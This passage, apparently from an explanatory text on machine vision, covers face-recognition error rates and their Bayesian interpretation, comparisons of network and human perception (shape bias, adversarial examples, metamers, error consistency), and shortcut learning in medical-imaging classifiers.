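12,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 12

The chance that a search produces at least one false match is 1 − (1 − false match rate)<sup>N</sup>, where N is the number of faces in the gallery. Here it is more than 99.99%. A threshold that works well for unlocking a phone would therefore return a dozen innocent people in almost every search.

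Smaller galleries can also produce frequent false alarms if there are enough searches. Grother gives the example of a casino with a list of 500 known cheats and a false match rate of one in a million. One innocent visitor in 2,000 would match someone on the list, so a casino with 10,000 visitors a day would get five false alarms daily.

The usual remedy is a higher threshold. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2020), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, calculated that to limit false alarms to one search in 400 in a gallery of 12 million people, a program needs a false match rate of about one in 10 billion. At that level it starts to miss people who are in the gallery. The best programs in that test put the wrong person first, or missed the right one, in little more than 0.1% of searches when there was no threshold. When the researchers allowed a false alarm in only one search in 1,000,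 the two best programs missed 4% to 7%. Old or poor photos of the right person scored no higher than good photos of twins and lookalikes. (The simple multiplication also doesn't fit every program. Some adjust their scores to the gallery, which can keep the number of false alarms roughly constant as it grows.)

NIST distinguishes two ways of running such a search. In identification, the program returns only candidates who score above a threshold, and often returns nobody. An airline that boards passengers by face needs this because staff can't check every result. In investigation, the program returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, such as eight or fifty, however low their scores, and a person reviews them. Police have traditionally searched this way. If the person in the photo isn't in the gallery, an investigative search still returns the full number of candidates, all of them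 wrong.

Some searches mix these methods. Grother says that a search with Clearview AI, a company that sells face search to police, can start with a high threshold. If it returns nothing, the operator can lower the threshold and get, for example, two leads that scored too low the first time.

### What an "85 percent match" means

Suppose a detective's screen shows a candidate with the words "85% match". The number is probably a score that the developer has placed on a scale from 0 to 100. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) warns that scores cannot be understood as probabilities. To get the chance that the candidate is the person in the photo, one needs Bayes' rule:

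P(same person | match) = (hit rate × prior) / (hit rate × prior + false match rate × (1 − prior))

The hit rate is the share of true pairs that score at least 85, say 99%. The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that do so, say one in a million. The prior is the chance, before anyone looks at the score, that this candidate is the person in the photo. If there is a 50% chance that the person is somewhere in a gallery of 12 million, the prior for any one entry is 1 in 24 million. The result is

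(0.99 / 24,000,000) / (0.99 / 24,000,000 + 1 / 1,000,000) ≈ 0.04

An "85% match" from this search has about a 4% chance of being right, because there are about 24 false candidates for every true one. At a passport gate, where perhaps 99% of travellers carry their own passport, a match with the same score from the same program would almost certainly be right.

Other evidence can change the prior just as much. If detectives had narrowed the case to 100 equally likely people before the search, without using the face, and one of them then matched, the chance that this was the right person would be about 99.99%. If they run the search first and then look for reasons to suspect the candidate, a resemblance to the person on the video is not further evidence, because everyone the program returns has that resemblance.

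The 4% is an average over all candidates above the threshold. A candidate who scores far above the others is more likely to be the right person, but how much more likely depends on how often strangers reach that score. The screen usually doesn't show that rate, and the developer may not know it for some groups of people.

### How errors vary with the person and the photo

Grother says a face search will succeed every time if it uses a recent leading program, the gallery contains a fairly recent photo of the person, the images haven't been manipulated, and problems with image quality are limited. He tried searching for his own 2004 portrait among photos of 12 million other people. In 2026, when he searched with a full profile view from 2014, programs ranked the portrait first, with a high score. When he used one particularly bad photo, the portrait did not appear in the top 50.

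Leading programs are still improving. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had come first in most categories of NIST's latest one-to-many test. It also said it had cut its errors on visa and border photos by more than 40% since 2025, but it did not give error rates in the announcement.

Missed matches and false matches have largely different causes. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes many missed matches to poor photography, which can affect some groups more than others. A camera that underexposes dark skin, or one at the wrong height for a very tall or short person, produces photos that match less well. False match rates vary between groups even with excellent photos, because some programs give higher scores to two different people from certain groups.

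Grother shows this for a 2023 program by the company Innovatrics, with the threshold set for about three false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall. Each comparison was between two people of the same sex, age group and country of birth, which NIST uses as a stand-in for ethnicity. Among Polish men aged 20 to 35, about one comparison in 16,000 was a false match. The rate was one in 200 among Kenyan women aged 20 or younger, and one in 72 among Nigerian women over 65. Under Bayes' rule, a match between photos of these older Nigerian women is therefore about 200 times weaker as evidence that they show the same person than a match between photos of the young Polish men, although the score itself would not show the difference.

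The make-up of the gallery also affects one-to-many searches. NIST found that one program produced false alarms about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for East European women. The gallery contained 3.4 times as many East Asian women, which created more chances of a false match but explains only a small part of the gap. With another program, no group had more than three times the rate for East European women. Some Chinese programs have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which suggests that the choice of training photos matters a great deal. Across most programs, though, false matches are more common for women, for Asian and African faces, and for the very young and the old. NIST advises owners to set the threshold for the group with the most false alarms, which means accepting more missed matches for everyone else.

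Age also affects how often programs miss a match. Grother reports that a 2024 program by Clearview AI missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men ten years after a gallery photo taken in their early teens. Programs did best with people who were between 30 and 60 in the gallery photo.

Identical twins remain hard to tell apart at any age, since they often score as high as two photos of one person. Very low resolution can also cause false matches. When Grother shrank faces to 32 by 24 pixels, pairs of different people got high scores, so a bad frame from a security camera can produce a false match with a high score.

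### Networks and trained people

In 2018, P. Jonathon Phillips and colleagues published the best-known comparison of networks and people. They gave 20 difficult pairs of face photos to 184 people, who rated each pair from "sure they are different" to "sure they are the same". As with the chest X-rays, the score is the chance that a same-person pair gets a higher rating than a different-person pair. The median score was 0.93 for forensic examiners, who compare faces professionally for courts; 0.83 for super-recognisers, who have an unusual natural talent for faces; and 0.68 for students. The researchers also tested four networks on the same pairs. The one from 2015 scored 0.68, equal to the student median, and the best one from 2017 scored 0.96.

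The groups overlapped a lot. The differences between examiners and super-recognisers were not statistically significant, and some people in both groups made no errors. Phillips and colleagues also found that averaging one examiner's ratings with the best network's worked better than averaging two examiners' ratings. So at that time the network and the examiners made partly different mistakes.

Networks have improved greatly since 2017. Grother now considers them far better than people at comparing strangers' faces, especially when the people are tired, hurried or untrained. A person can know roughly 5,000 faces, while a program can store as many as its computers have room for. People may still be better at recognising someone they know well, telling twins apart, and ruling out a match because of a small detail, such as a mole that appears in only one photo.

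In an investigative search, the reviewer usually has to compare strangers whom the program picked out because they look alike, which is the hardest kind of comparison. Even trained reviewers often choose the wrong face, and police have arrested innocent people after such searches.

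## How machine recognition differs from human perception

A network and a person can both label nearly every photograph in a test set correctly while using different information. Ordinary photographs rarely reveal the difference, because a real cat has both the outline and the fur of a cat, and either may be enough to identify it. Researchers therefore create images and sounds for which different strategies lead to different answers, or check whether networks and people get the same pictures wrong.

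### Shape and texture

In the best-known of these images, a program has replaced a tabby cat's fur with elephant skin. People call it a cat, but ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 such images from 16 everyday categories for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (CNNs are convolutional neural networks). Participants saw each image for a fraction of a second, followed by a noise pattern that limited further processing in the brain, and then clicked on one of 16 category icons. Shape bias is the share of answers matching the shape, among those matching either the shape or the texture. It was 96% for people, 43% for AlexNet and 22% for ResNet-50.

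The training photographs largely explain this reliance on texture. One network could only combine evidence from windows of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to contain most outlines. Its five best guesses still included the right ImageNet category for 70% of photographs, so the loss can fall substantially without any information about overall shape. Researchers also repainted every training photograph in the style of a random painting, so that surface texture no longer predicted the label. The same ResNet-50 design, trained on these pictures, had a shape bias of 81%.

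Later networks have come close to the human shape bias or passed it. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) lists a shape bias of 87% for ViT-22B, a Google transformer with 22 billion weights, and 99% for Imagen, a Google image generator that researchers adapted to classify pictures. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that networks relied markedly more on shape when their training also used language.

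A high shape-bias score can mislead, though. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. They also found that many of the original images are hard to recognise. When convolutional networks could choose among all their categories, they named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. People struggled with the textures too, and their agreement with one another was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

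In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) criticise other parts of the experiment. The borrowed texture covered the background as well as the object, so it took up more area than the shape. Participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead damaged one cue at a time. Cutting the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the squares disrupts the overall layout but leaves many parts intact, while a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up small outlines, such as that of an ear. A smoothing filter removes fine texture and keeps most edges. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained.

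| | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| CLIP (transformer) | 96% | 76% | 95% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy when outlines were broken up than when texture was removed. Only 20 people took part, and shuffling squares of the images creates artificial edges that might disturb a network for reasons unrelated to shape. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that convolutional networks rely mainly on surface texture. They do seem to depend on small-scale detail much more than people do, though better training often reduces this dependence. The features that networks rely on also vary with the task. In the same study, networks for medical images depended more on colour, and those for satellite images more on texture.

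Different types of network may process texture differently. In *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026) showed 51 people three textures for a fifth of a second and asked which was the odd one out. Activations from three transformers predicted people's answers better than activations from VGG-19, an older convolutional network. The researchers suggest that the transformer design is responsible. But two of the three transformers, CLIP and DINOv2, learned from more than 100 times as many images as VGG-19, so the extra data could equally explain the result.

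### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, in a calculated way, to make a network give a wrong answer. The change to an image can be too faint for a person to notice.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) traced the effect to the arithmetic of weighted sums. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a network's score for "dog" were simply a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights that have an average size of 0.01, some positive and some negative. The smallest change that an ordinary image file can store is 1/255. If every number with a positive weight goes up by 1/255 and every number with a negative weight goes down by 1/255, all the changes push the score in the same direction. The total is

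150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

With a sigmoid output, this is enough to raise a score from −3 to 2.9, and the probability from 5% to 95%. If the same tiny steps went up and down at random, they would mostly cancel and the score would move by about 0.015, because the typical size of a random sum grows only with the square root of the number of terms. This is why faint camera noise usually does no harm, while a calculated pattern of the same strength can.

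According to the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a small change to the input can alter the network's answer only if the original score is small compared with the overall size of the weights. The new answer is a mistake only if the true category has stayed the same.

The bends in a deep network's activation functions, however, divide it into many linear pieces, so it is not a single weighted sum. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) calculated exactly where these bends lie on the straight line from an image to its adversarial version. The two images lay on different pieces, although they should share one if the linear explanation is right for deep networks. There were also more bends in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The sum above shows how tiny changes can add up, but it can't fully explain adversarial images in deep networks.

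In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed that these faint patterns are real features of the categories, which predict the label even though people can't see them. They altered each photograph in a collection until an existing network classified it as a randomly chosen category, then labelled the photograph with that category. A person would see clear pictures with mostly wrong labels, such as a dog labelled "ship". The researchers trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. It classified about 63% of them correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among ten categories. It could not have learned to do this from the visible content of the training pictures, so it must have learned from the faint patterns.

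On this view, the network has done what the loss rewards. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) reviews this explanation alongside several geometric ones, and the explanations are compatible. People may also be slightly sensitive to the patterns. In 2023, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two faintly altered versions of the same picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Participants picked the version altered towards "cat" somewhat more often than chance.

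The main defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from altered images that are generated during training and given their correct labels. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) reported side effects in five networks trained this way. Stronger training increased the networks' shape bias but made them worse at recognising randomly degraded images. Turning a picture by 90 degrees led to a 50% drop in accuracy.

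Robustness has improved slowly. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported a network that got well over 90% of small photographs right without an attack, and 74% when an attacker could change every pixel by up to 8/255 of its full range. They estimated that with more data and computing power, accuracy under attack would level off at about 90%. People also get only about 90% of such altered pictures right, because some no longer clearly show the original object. These figures apply only to the kind and size of change tested, so a network may not withstand a different one.

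### Model metamers

In an adversarial example, a change that people can't see alters the network's answer. Other changes make a picture unrecognisable to people but leave the network's activations almost the same. Jenelle Feather and colleagues studied these altered pictures in a 2023 paper. They called them "metamers", a term from colour science for lights that look the same but contain different wavelengths.

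To make a model metamer, the researchers start with a natural image, choose a layer of a trained network and record its activations. Then they feed in random noise and use gradient descent to adjust the noise, while the weights stay fixed. The program minimises, in essence,

loss = ‖a(x) − a(x₀)‖ / ‖a(x₀)‖

where x₀ is the natural image, x is the image under construction, a( ) is the list of activations at the chosen layer, and the bars stand for the length of a list of numbers. The researchers kept a result only if the activations matched far better than those of two unrelated natural images, and if the network also put it in the same category as the original.

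They then asked people to sort the metamers into 16 categories. Metamers from early layers still looked like the original object, but recognition dropped with depth. People often could not recognise metamers from late layers at all, and many of these looked like noise or a jumble of coloured patterns. The team found the same with sound, using networks that identify which of 793 words occurs in the middle of a two-second recording. Listeners could not make out any word in many of the late-layer metamers.

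A recognition system has to discard some differences, as pooling does with the exact position of an edge. The metamers show that networks also treat as equivalent many inputs that people can tell apart. Most of these equivalences were peculiar to one network. When people couldn't recognise a network's metamers, other networks usually couldn't either, so the task can't have required the network to treat those inputs alike.

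Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise, but people still recognised them much less reliably than the networks did. Metamers of networks trained without labels were also hard for people to recognise. A network's resistance to adversarial examples did not reliably predict how recognisable its metamers would be. The comparison is one-sided because nobody can adjust an image until all the activity it produces in a person's visual cortex matches the activity produced by another image. Cameras don't produce such images, so a network with strange metamers can still work well on real photographs.

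### Which things belong together

Metamers are different inputs that a network treats as the same. Researchers can also study which inputs it treats as similar. In an odd-one-out test, a participant sees three pictures and picks the one that fits least well with the other two. The THINGS collection contains about 4.7 million of these choices, covering 1,854 kinds of object.

Researchers can run the test on a network by comparing its embeddings of the three pictures. A program computes the similarity of each pair, and the picture outside the most similar pair is the odd one out. A softmax turns the similarities into probabilities. If a cat and a dog have a similarity of 3, and each has a similarity of 2 to a teapot, the teapot has a 58% probability of being the odd one out, and the cat and the dog have 21% each.

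Networks often group pictures by background colour or surface where people group them by kind. Shown a cat, a starfish and another animal, for example, a network may set the cat apart because of its background. In 2025 Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues published a method called AligNet in *Nature* that reduces such disagreements. They first made a teacher network by keeping SigLIP's weights fixed and training a small extra transformation of its embeddings to predict the human choices in THINGS. They then used the teacher to label far more new triplets of ImageNet photographs than they could have paid people to judge. Finally, they trained other networks to match the teacher's probabilities for each triplet, with a penalty for moving too far from their original weights. Training on probabilities instead of a single right answer also teaches these networks how close the options were.

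The team compared the networks' choices with new judgements from people. On triplets that call for broad distinctions, such as animal or vehicle, the original networks matched people's choices about 36% to 57% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. After AligNet training, they matched about 66% to 69% of the time. People agreed with one another about 62% of the time. A network can exceed this figure because it can learn the most common answer, while individual people sometimes give a rarer one. The gains were smaller for fine distinctions within a category. The retrained networks also tended to do better at learning a new category from a few examples and at handling images unlike those they were trained on.

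AligNet shows that networks can be built without the mismatch between their similarity judgements and people's. But most of its training signal comes from a network that imitates people, and that signal covers only one kind of judgement about pictures of objects. Even when a network and a person agree that a teapot is the odd one out, they may have different reasons.

### Mistakes on the same images

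If two systems recognise objects in the same way, they should find the same pictures difficult. Comparing accuracy can't show this, since both could get 90% right and fail on completely different images. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore used a statistic known as Cohen's kappa (κ), which they call error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

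Two observers agree on an image if both get it right or both get it wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the images and both be wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so the expected agreement is 82%. Suppose that they actually agree on 85%. Then

κ = (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17

κ is low despite 85% agreement because two accurate observers would agree on most images even if their errors were unrelated. In a test of 1,000 images, each observer makes 100 errors. They share 25 of these errors, compared with the 10 expected by chance. If they shared all 100, κ would be 1.

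On the images with conflicting shape and texture, κ was 0.33 between two people and only 0.07 between ResNet-50 and a person. It was 0.71 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network whose designers modelled it on the visual cortex and gave it feedback connections. A second network trained on the same photographs may therefore be a poor check on the first. The earlier experiment with forensic face examiners suggests that a network and a person can complement each other better.

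In a 2021 study, Geirhos and colleagues compared 52 networks with 90 people on 17 collections of altered images. The best networks were more accurate than people, who saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, but they still got different images wrong than people did. On sketches, silhouettes and three other collections, more accurate networks also made more human-like errors, and training on more data helped a lot. On the other 12, which included noise and false colours, higher accuracy did not make the errors more human-like. The researchers suggest that networks with different designs make similar errors because they learn the same shortcuts from the same photographs.

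Small differences between networks on this measure mean little. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) calculated confidence intervals and concluded that the gap between people and networks is probably real, but that the measure is too noisy to rank the networks.

Wolff and colleagues found a simple cause for part of the gap. Imagen had made the most human-like errors of any network, and other researchers had suggested that this might be because it learned to generate images. But Imagen also shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels before classifying it, which removes fine detail. So Wolff and colleagues blurred the test images for OpenCLIP, an openly available version of CLIP, without retraining the network.

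| | Shape bias | κ with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| OpenCLIP, sharp images | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 0.96 | 0.37 | 0.72 |

The human eye and early visual processing also filter out fine detail, especially when a picture appears for only a fifth of a second. The best blur roughly matched this filter. Earlier comparisons had therefore given the networks detail that the participants had no time to take in, and this difference in input explains some of the apparent difference in how they recognised objects. With more time, people might make fewer and different errors.

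The blurred network lost six percentage points of accuracy, and some trade-off between accuracy and sharing errors with people is unavoidable. An observer who makes no errors can't share any with people, so κ approaches 0 as accuracy approaches 100%. Wolff and colleagues expect a machine that is more accurate than people to use features that people don't use.

The training objective may still affect how closely a network matches human perception. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained 11 versions of one network design, varying only the mix of two objectives: predicting the label from the image, and modelling which images are likely to occur. On six comparisons with people, including error consistency, judgements of how glossy a surface looks, and which parts of a picture matter for recognising it, the closest match always came from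 a mixture. The best share for the second objective ranged from about 30% to 80%. The researchers' plausible explanation is that a patch of fur may be enough to predict "cat", but a likely image of a cat has to fit together as a whole. The mixed networks' errors were still less human-like than those of Imagen, which had far more training data.

How similar networks and people appear also depends on how hard the images are to recognise. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) sorted 65 kinds and degrees of distortion by how much they reduced people's accuracy. With the most severe distortions, people were guessing and hardly agreed with one another, so a low κ between a network and a person doesn't show that the two recognise images differently. With mild and strong distortions, networks trained on images and text together were the most consistently human-like,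 but no network agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other.

### Similarities, and the dispute over networks as models of vision

Networks develop some quirks of human vision without being trained to have them. In 2021, Georgin Jacob and colleagues tested for these quirks by comparing distances between embeddings. For example, people confuse a shape with its left-right mirror image more easily than with its upside-down one, so a network with the same quirk should place the left-right pair closer together. Networks trained to recognise objects passed this test. They also followed Weber's law, which says that whether people notice a change depends on its size relative to the original, so a difference of one centimetre is obvious on a short line and hard to see on a long one.

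A network trained on faces reproduced the Thatcher illusion. If someone turns the eyes and mouth in a portrait upside down, the face looks grotesque, but much less so when the whole portrait is turned upside down. The network's representations of the normal and altered faces were also farther apart when the faces were upright.

The trained networks lacked other human effects. They didn't represent three-dimensional shape as people do, or treat a partly hidden object as continuing behind whatever covers it. People tend to take in the overall form of a figure before its details. Networks with random weights showed a similar advantage for overall form, but it disappeared after training, which fits the finding that ordinary training favours small-scale detail.

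Neuroscientists use networks as models of the visual system partly because their activations predict neural activity in the visual cortex of monkeys and people fairly well. In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues objected that this evidence is mostly correlational. Shape and texture are correlated in natural photographs, so a network that uses texture can predict the activity of neurons that respond to shape. They argued that researchers should instead run controlled experiments that change one factor at a time, and that networks explain few of the results psychologists have obtained this way. A reply, *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023), proposed better data and learning algorithms.

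One recent result supports the objection. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 networks on Brain-Score, a set of tests of how well a network predicts brain activity and human behaviour. It also measured how well each network's activations grouped 5,640 textures into 47 categories that people use, such as "striped" and "woven". The best grouping captured about half of the information in the human categories, and networks with higher Brain-Scores did not group the textures better. With only 12 networks, the study could have missed a modest relationship, but it showed that a good Brain-Score didn't guarantee human-like texture perception.

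Differences between people and networks can also come from the way researchers choose the test images. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses an experiment by Shimon Ullman and colleagues, who cropped or blurred photographs until most people could no longer recognise the object. The last small reduction lowered people's recognition rate by 71 percentage points, but that of computer programs by only 14. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features that the programs lacked. In a later experiment, a machine chose the crops at the point where its own recognition failed. The small reduction then affected a network considerably and people little.

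## Right answers from cues nobody intended

While a network trains, the program records the loss on the training images and the validation images after each pass. These loss curves show the trainer whether the network is still improving and whether it has begun to memorise. After training, the trainer can also measure accuracy on the test set and list the images the network got wrong. All these records come from comparing outputs with labels, so they can be identical for the two networks in the earlier example, one of which detects a dog's snout and the other the grass it stands on. The error list helps only if the test set contains exceptions, such as a dog on a beach, and someone notices what those images have in common.

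Grass would be a shortcut here, meaning a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but that the trainer didn't intend the network to use. Researchers call relying on such cues the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Berlin that seemed to understand spoken questions in the early 1900s. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was responding to subtle facial expressions and couldn't answer when the questioner's face was hidden.

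*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes an image classifier that relied on a source tag, a line of text in the corner of the picture, to recognise horses. The classifier used an older method than deep learning. About a fifth of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, had such a tag. When the researchers cut the tag off a picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

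A deep network trained on the same collection depended on the horse and rider instead, and removing the tag barely changed its output. But it used a different shortcut for aeroplanes. The network needed square images, so a program padded the edges of each photo, and for aeroplanes the padding was usually plain sky blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had looked through heatmaps, overlays that mark the parts of an image said to have mattered most, for all 20 categories without noticing this shortcut. They found it only when a program sorted the heatmaps into groups.

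### A network that recognises only the hospital

Suppose two hospitals supply 1,000 scans each. At hospital A, 30% of the scans show a disease, and at hospital B only 1% do. A network learns only to recognise which hospital took a scan, perhaps from the typeface of the labels. It outputs a probability of disease of 0.30 for every scan from A and 0.01 for every scan from B.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
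|---|---|---|
| Scans with the disease | 300 | 10 |
| Scans without it | 700 | 990 |

The usual score is the AUC, another name for the AUROC: the chance that a random scan with the disease gets a higher output than a random scan without it. A tie counts as half. There are 310 × 1,690 = 523,900 ways to pair a scan with the disease and one without. The scan with the disease gets the higher output in 300 × 990 = 297,000 of them, and the two outputs tie in 300 × 700 + 10 × 990 = 219,900. So

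AUC = (297,000 + ½ × 219,900) / 523,900 ≈ 0.78

Within either hospital the AUC is 0.5, because the network gives every scan the same output and so every pair is a tie. This makes it useless to a doctor at A. Yet its probabilities are correct on average, since exactly 30% of the scans it rates at 0.30 show the disease. If the threshold lies between the two outputs, all 700 false alarms come from A, but a trainer can see this only if someone recorded which hospital each scan came from.

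*Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a real case of this kind. The researchers pooled chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% had a pneumonia label, with the NIH collection, where 1.2% did. Ranking the pooled test images by hospital alone predicted the pneumonia label with an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on both collections scored 0.931 on the pooled test images, but only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai and 0.733 on those from NIH. Networks trained on one hospital's images scored about the same on that hospital's test images, with 0.802 for Mount Sinai and 0.750 for NIH. Pooling therefore raised the overall score without making the network better at finding pneumonia within either hospital. The network trained on both collections scored 0.815 on X-rays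 from Indiana, which were not in its training data.

The researchers also trained a network to name the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One cue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view to mark left or right, but there were many others. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

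To test whether pneumonia networks use this, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%.

| Pneumonia rate in training | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at each hospital | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| Mount Sinai 9.9%, NIH 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| Mount Sinai 0.1%, NIH 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

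As the hospital became a more useful cue, the network did better on test images from those hospitals and worse on images from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia. Even so, the experiment is stronger evidence of a shortcut than a drop in performance at a new hospital would be on its own, because such a drop could have other causes, such as different labelling.

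### COVID-19, knees and hips

Early in the pandemic, many researchers took their X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and their other X-rays from another, so any visible difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this design with 408 COVID-19 images collected from scientific papers and websites, plus X-rays from NIH. Their networks did very well on test images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. The gap remained when the team used simpler networks, and when they counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

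DeGrave and colleagues then edited images to test particular cues. The markers for left and right had a different style in each source, so they swapped the markers between an image with COVID-19 and one without. The odds the network gave for COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the patient without it and fell by a factor of about 280 for the patient with it. Swapping random patches of the same size almost always had a smaller effect. In another image, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, raised the odds about 700-fold.

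In 2024, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study. A network that detects pneumonia or COVID-19 could get at least some of its score from signs in the lungs, but there is no plausible medical sign of these dietary habits in a knee. The predictions were still surprisingly accurate, according to Dartmouth Health, the hospital group where Schilling works. In a separate paper, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that a network could identify with more than 95% accuracy which clinic had taken a knee X-ray, and that the clinics' patients differed. If people in one city drink more beer, recognising the clinic helps to predict who drinks it.

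Much of a diagnostic score can come from such cues. In 2019 Marcus Badgeley and colleagues trained a network that detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.78. They then selected test images so that patients with and without fractures were similar in characteristics like age and in details of their care, such as the scanner used. The AUC fell to 0.52, close to chance. *Who Is the Surgeon Now*, a review of AI in orthopaedics, treats hip fractures as the standard example of this problem.

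### Shortcuts without labels

Networks trained without category labels also learn shortcuts, and many other systems can inherit these shortcuts. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, built a COVID-19 classifier on the embeddings of PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images. Its accuracy was 88.6%. It correctly classified all 45 negative test images from NIH, but misclassified 10 of the 25 negative images that came from the same source as the positive ones. The researchers traced the problem to PubMedCLIP itself, which gave COVID-19 images similar embeddings partly because they had similar text printed on them.

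CLIP's training rewards this, since text in a picture often helps to match the picture with its caption. When Kauffmann and colleagues added a logo to every picture in a truck-recognition test, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. The logo barely affected two networks trained to match different crops of the same picture. But in pictures of fish, those networks' embeddings depended mostly on the people in the background, and their accuracy fell by 4 and 8 percentage points on a set where every picture included a person. The training objective therefore influences which shortcuts a network learns, even when the pictures are the same.

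An improvement in image quality can also expose a shortcut. The same researchers tested a simple program that flags a factory product if its photo differs too much from photos of flawless ones. It missed 4% of defective products, but 26% after they switched to a better method of shrinking the photos. The old method had left fine pixel noise in the photos, and this noise had been raising the program's scores. A deep network for the same job also got worse, though less so.

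### Equal scores, different networks

In some image collections, a network can get the best possible score only by using the shortcut. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous, and the marks may reflect things the doctors know that the photo doesn't show. Often, though, the data favour neither the shortcut nor the intended cue. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on test images like the training images. These networks may still behave differently on other images.

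A network with only two weights shows how this happens. Let its output for "dog" be

a × snout + b × grass

where snout and grass are each 1 if present and 0 if not. In the training photos, every dog has a snout and stands on grass, and the other pictures contain neither. Only the sum a + b affects the loss, so gradient descent always changes both weights by the same amount and stops when they add up to 1. If they start at a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, they end at 0.4 and 0.6. If they start at 0.5 and −0.1, they end at 0.8 and 0.2. Both networks are perfect on the training photos and on any similar test set. For a dog on a beach, the first outputs 0.4 and the second 0.8, so with a threshold of 0.5 only the second recognises the dog. The difference comes entirely from the random starting weights.

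D'Amour and colleagues found the same effect in full-sized networks. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random numbers used in training. Accuracy on the ordinary test photos averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's score on the ordinary photos barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones. Pairs of these networks gave different answers for 16% of the ordinary photos and 51% of the photos in ObjectNet, which show familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

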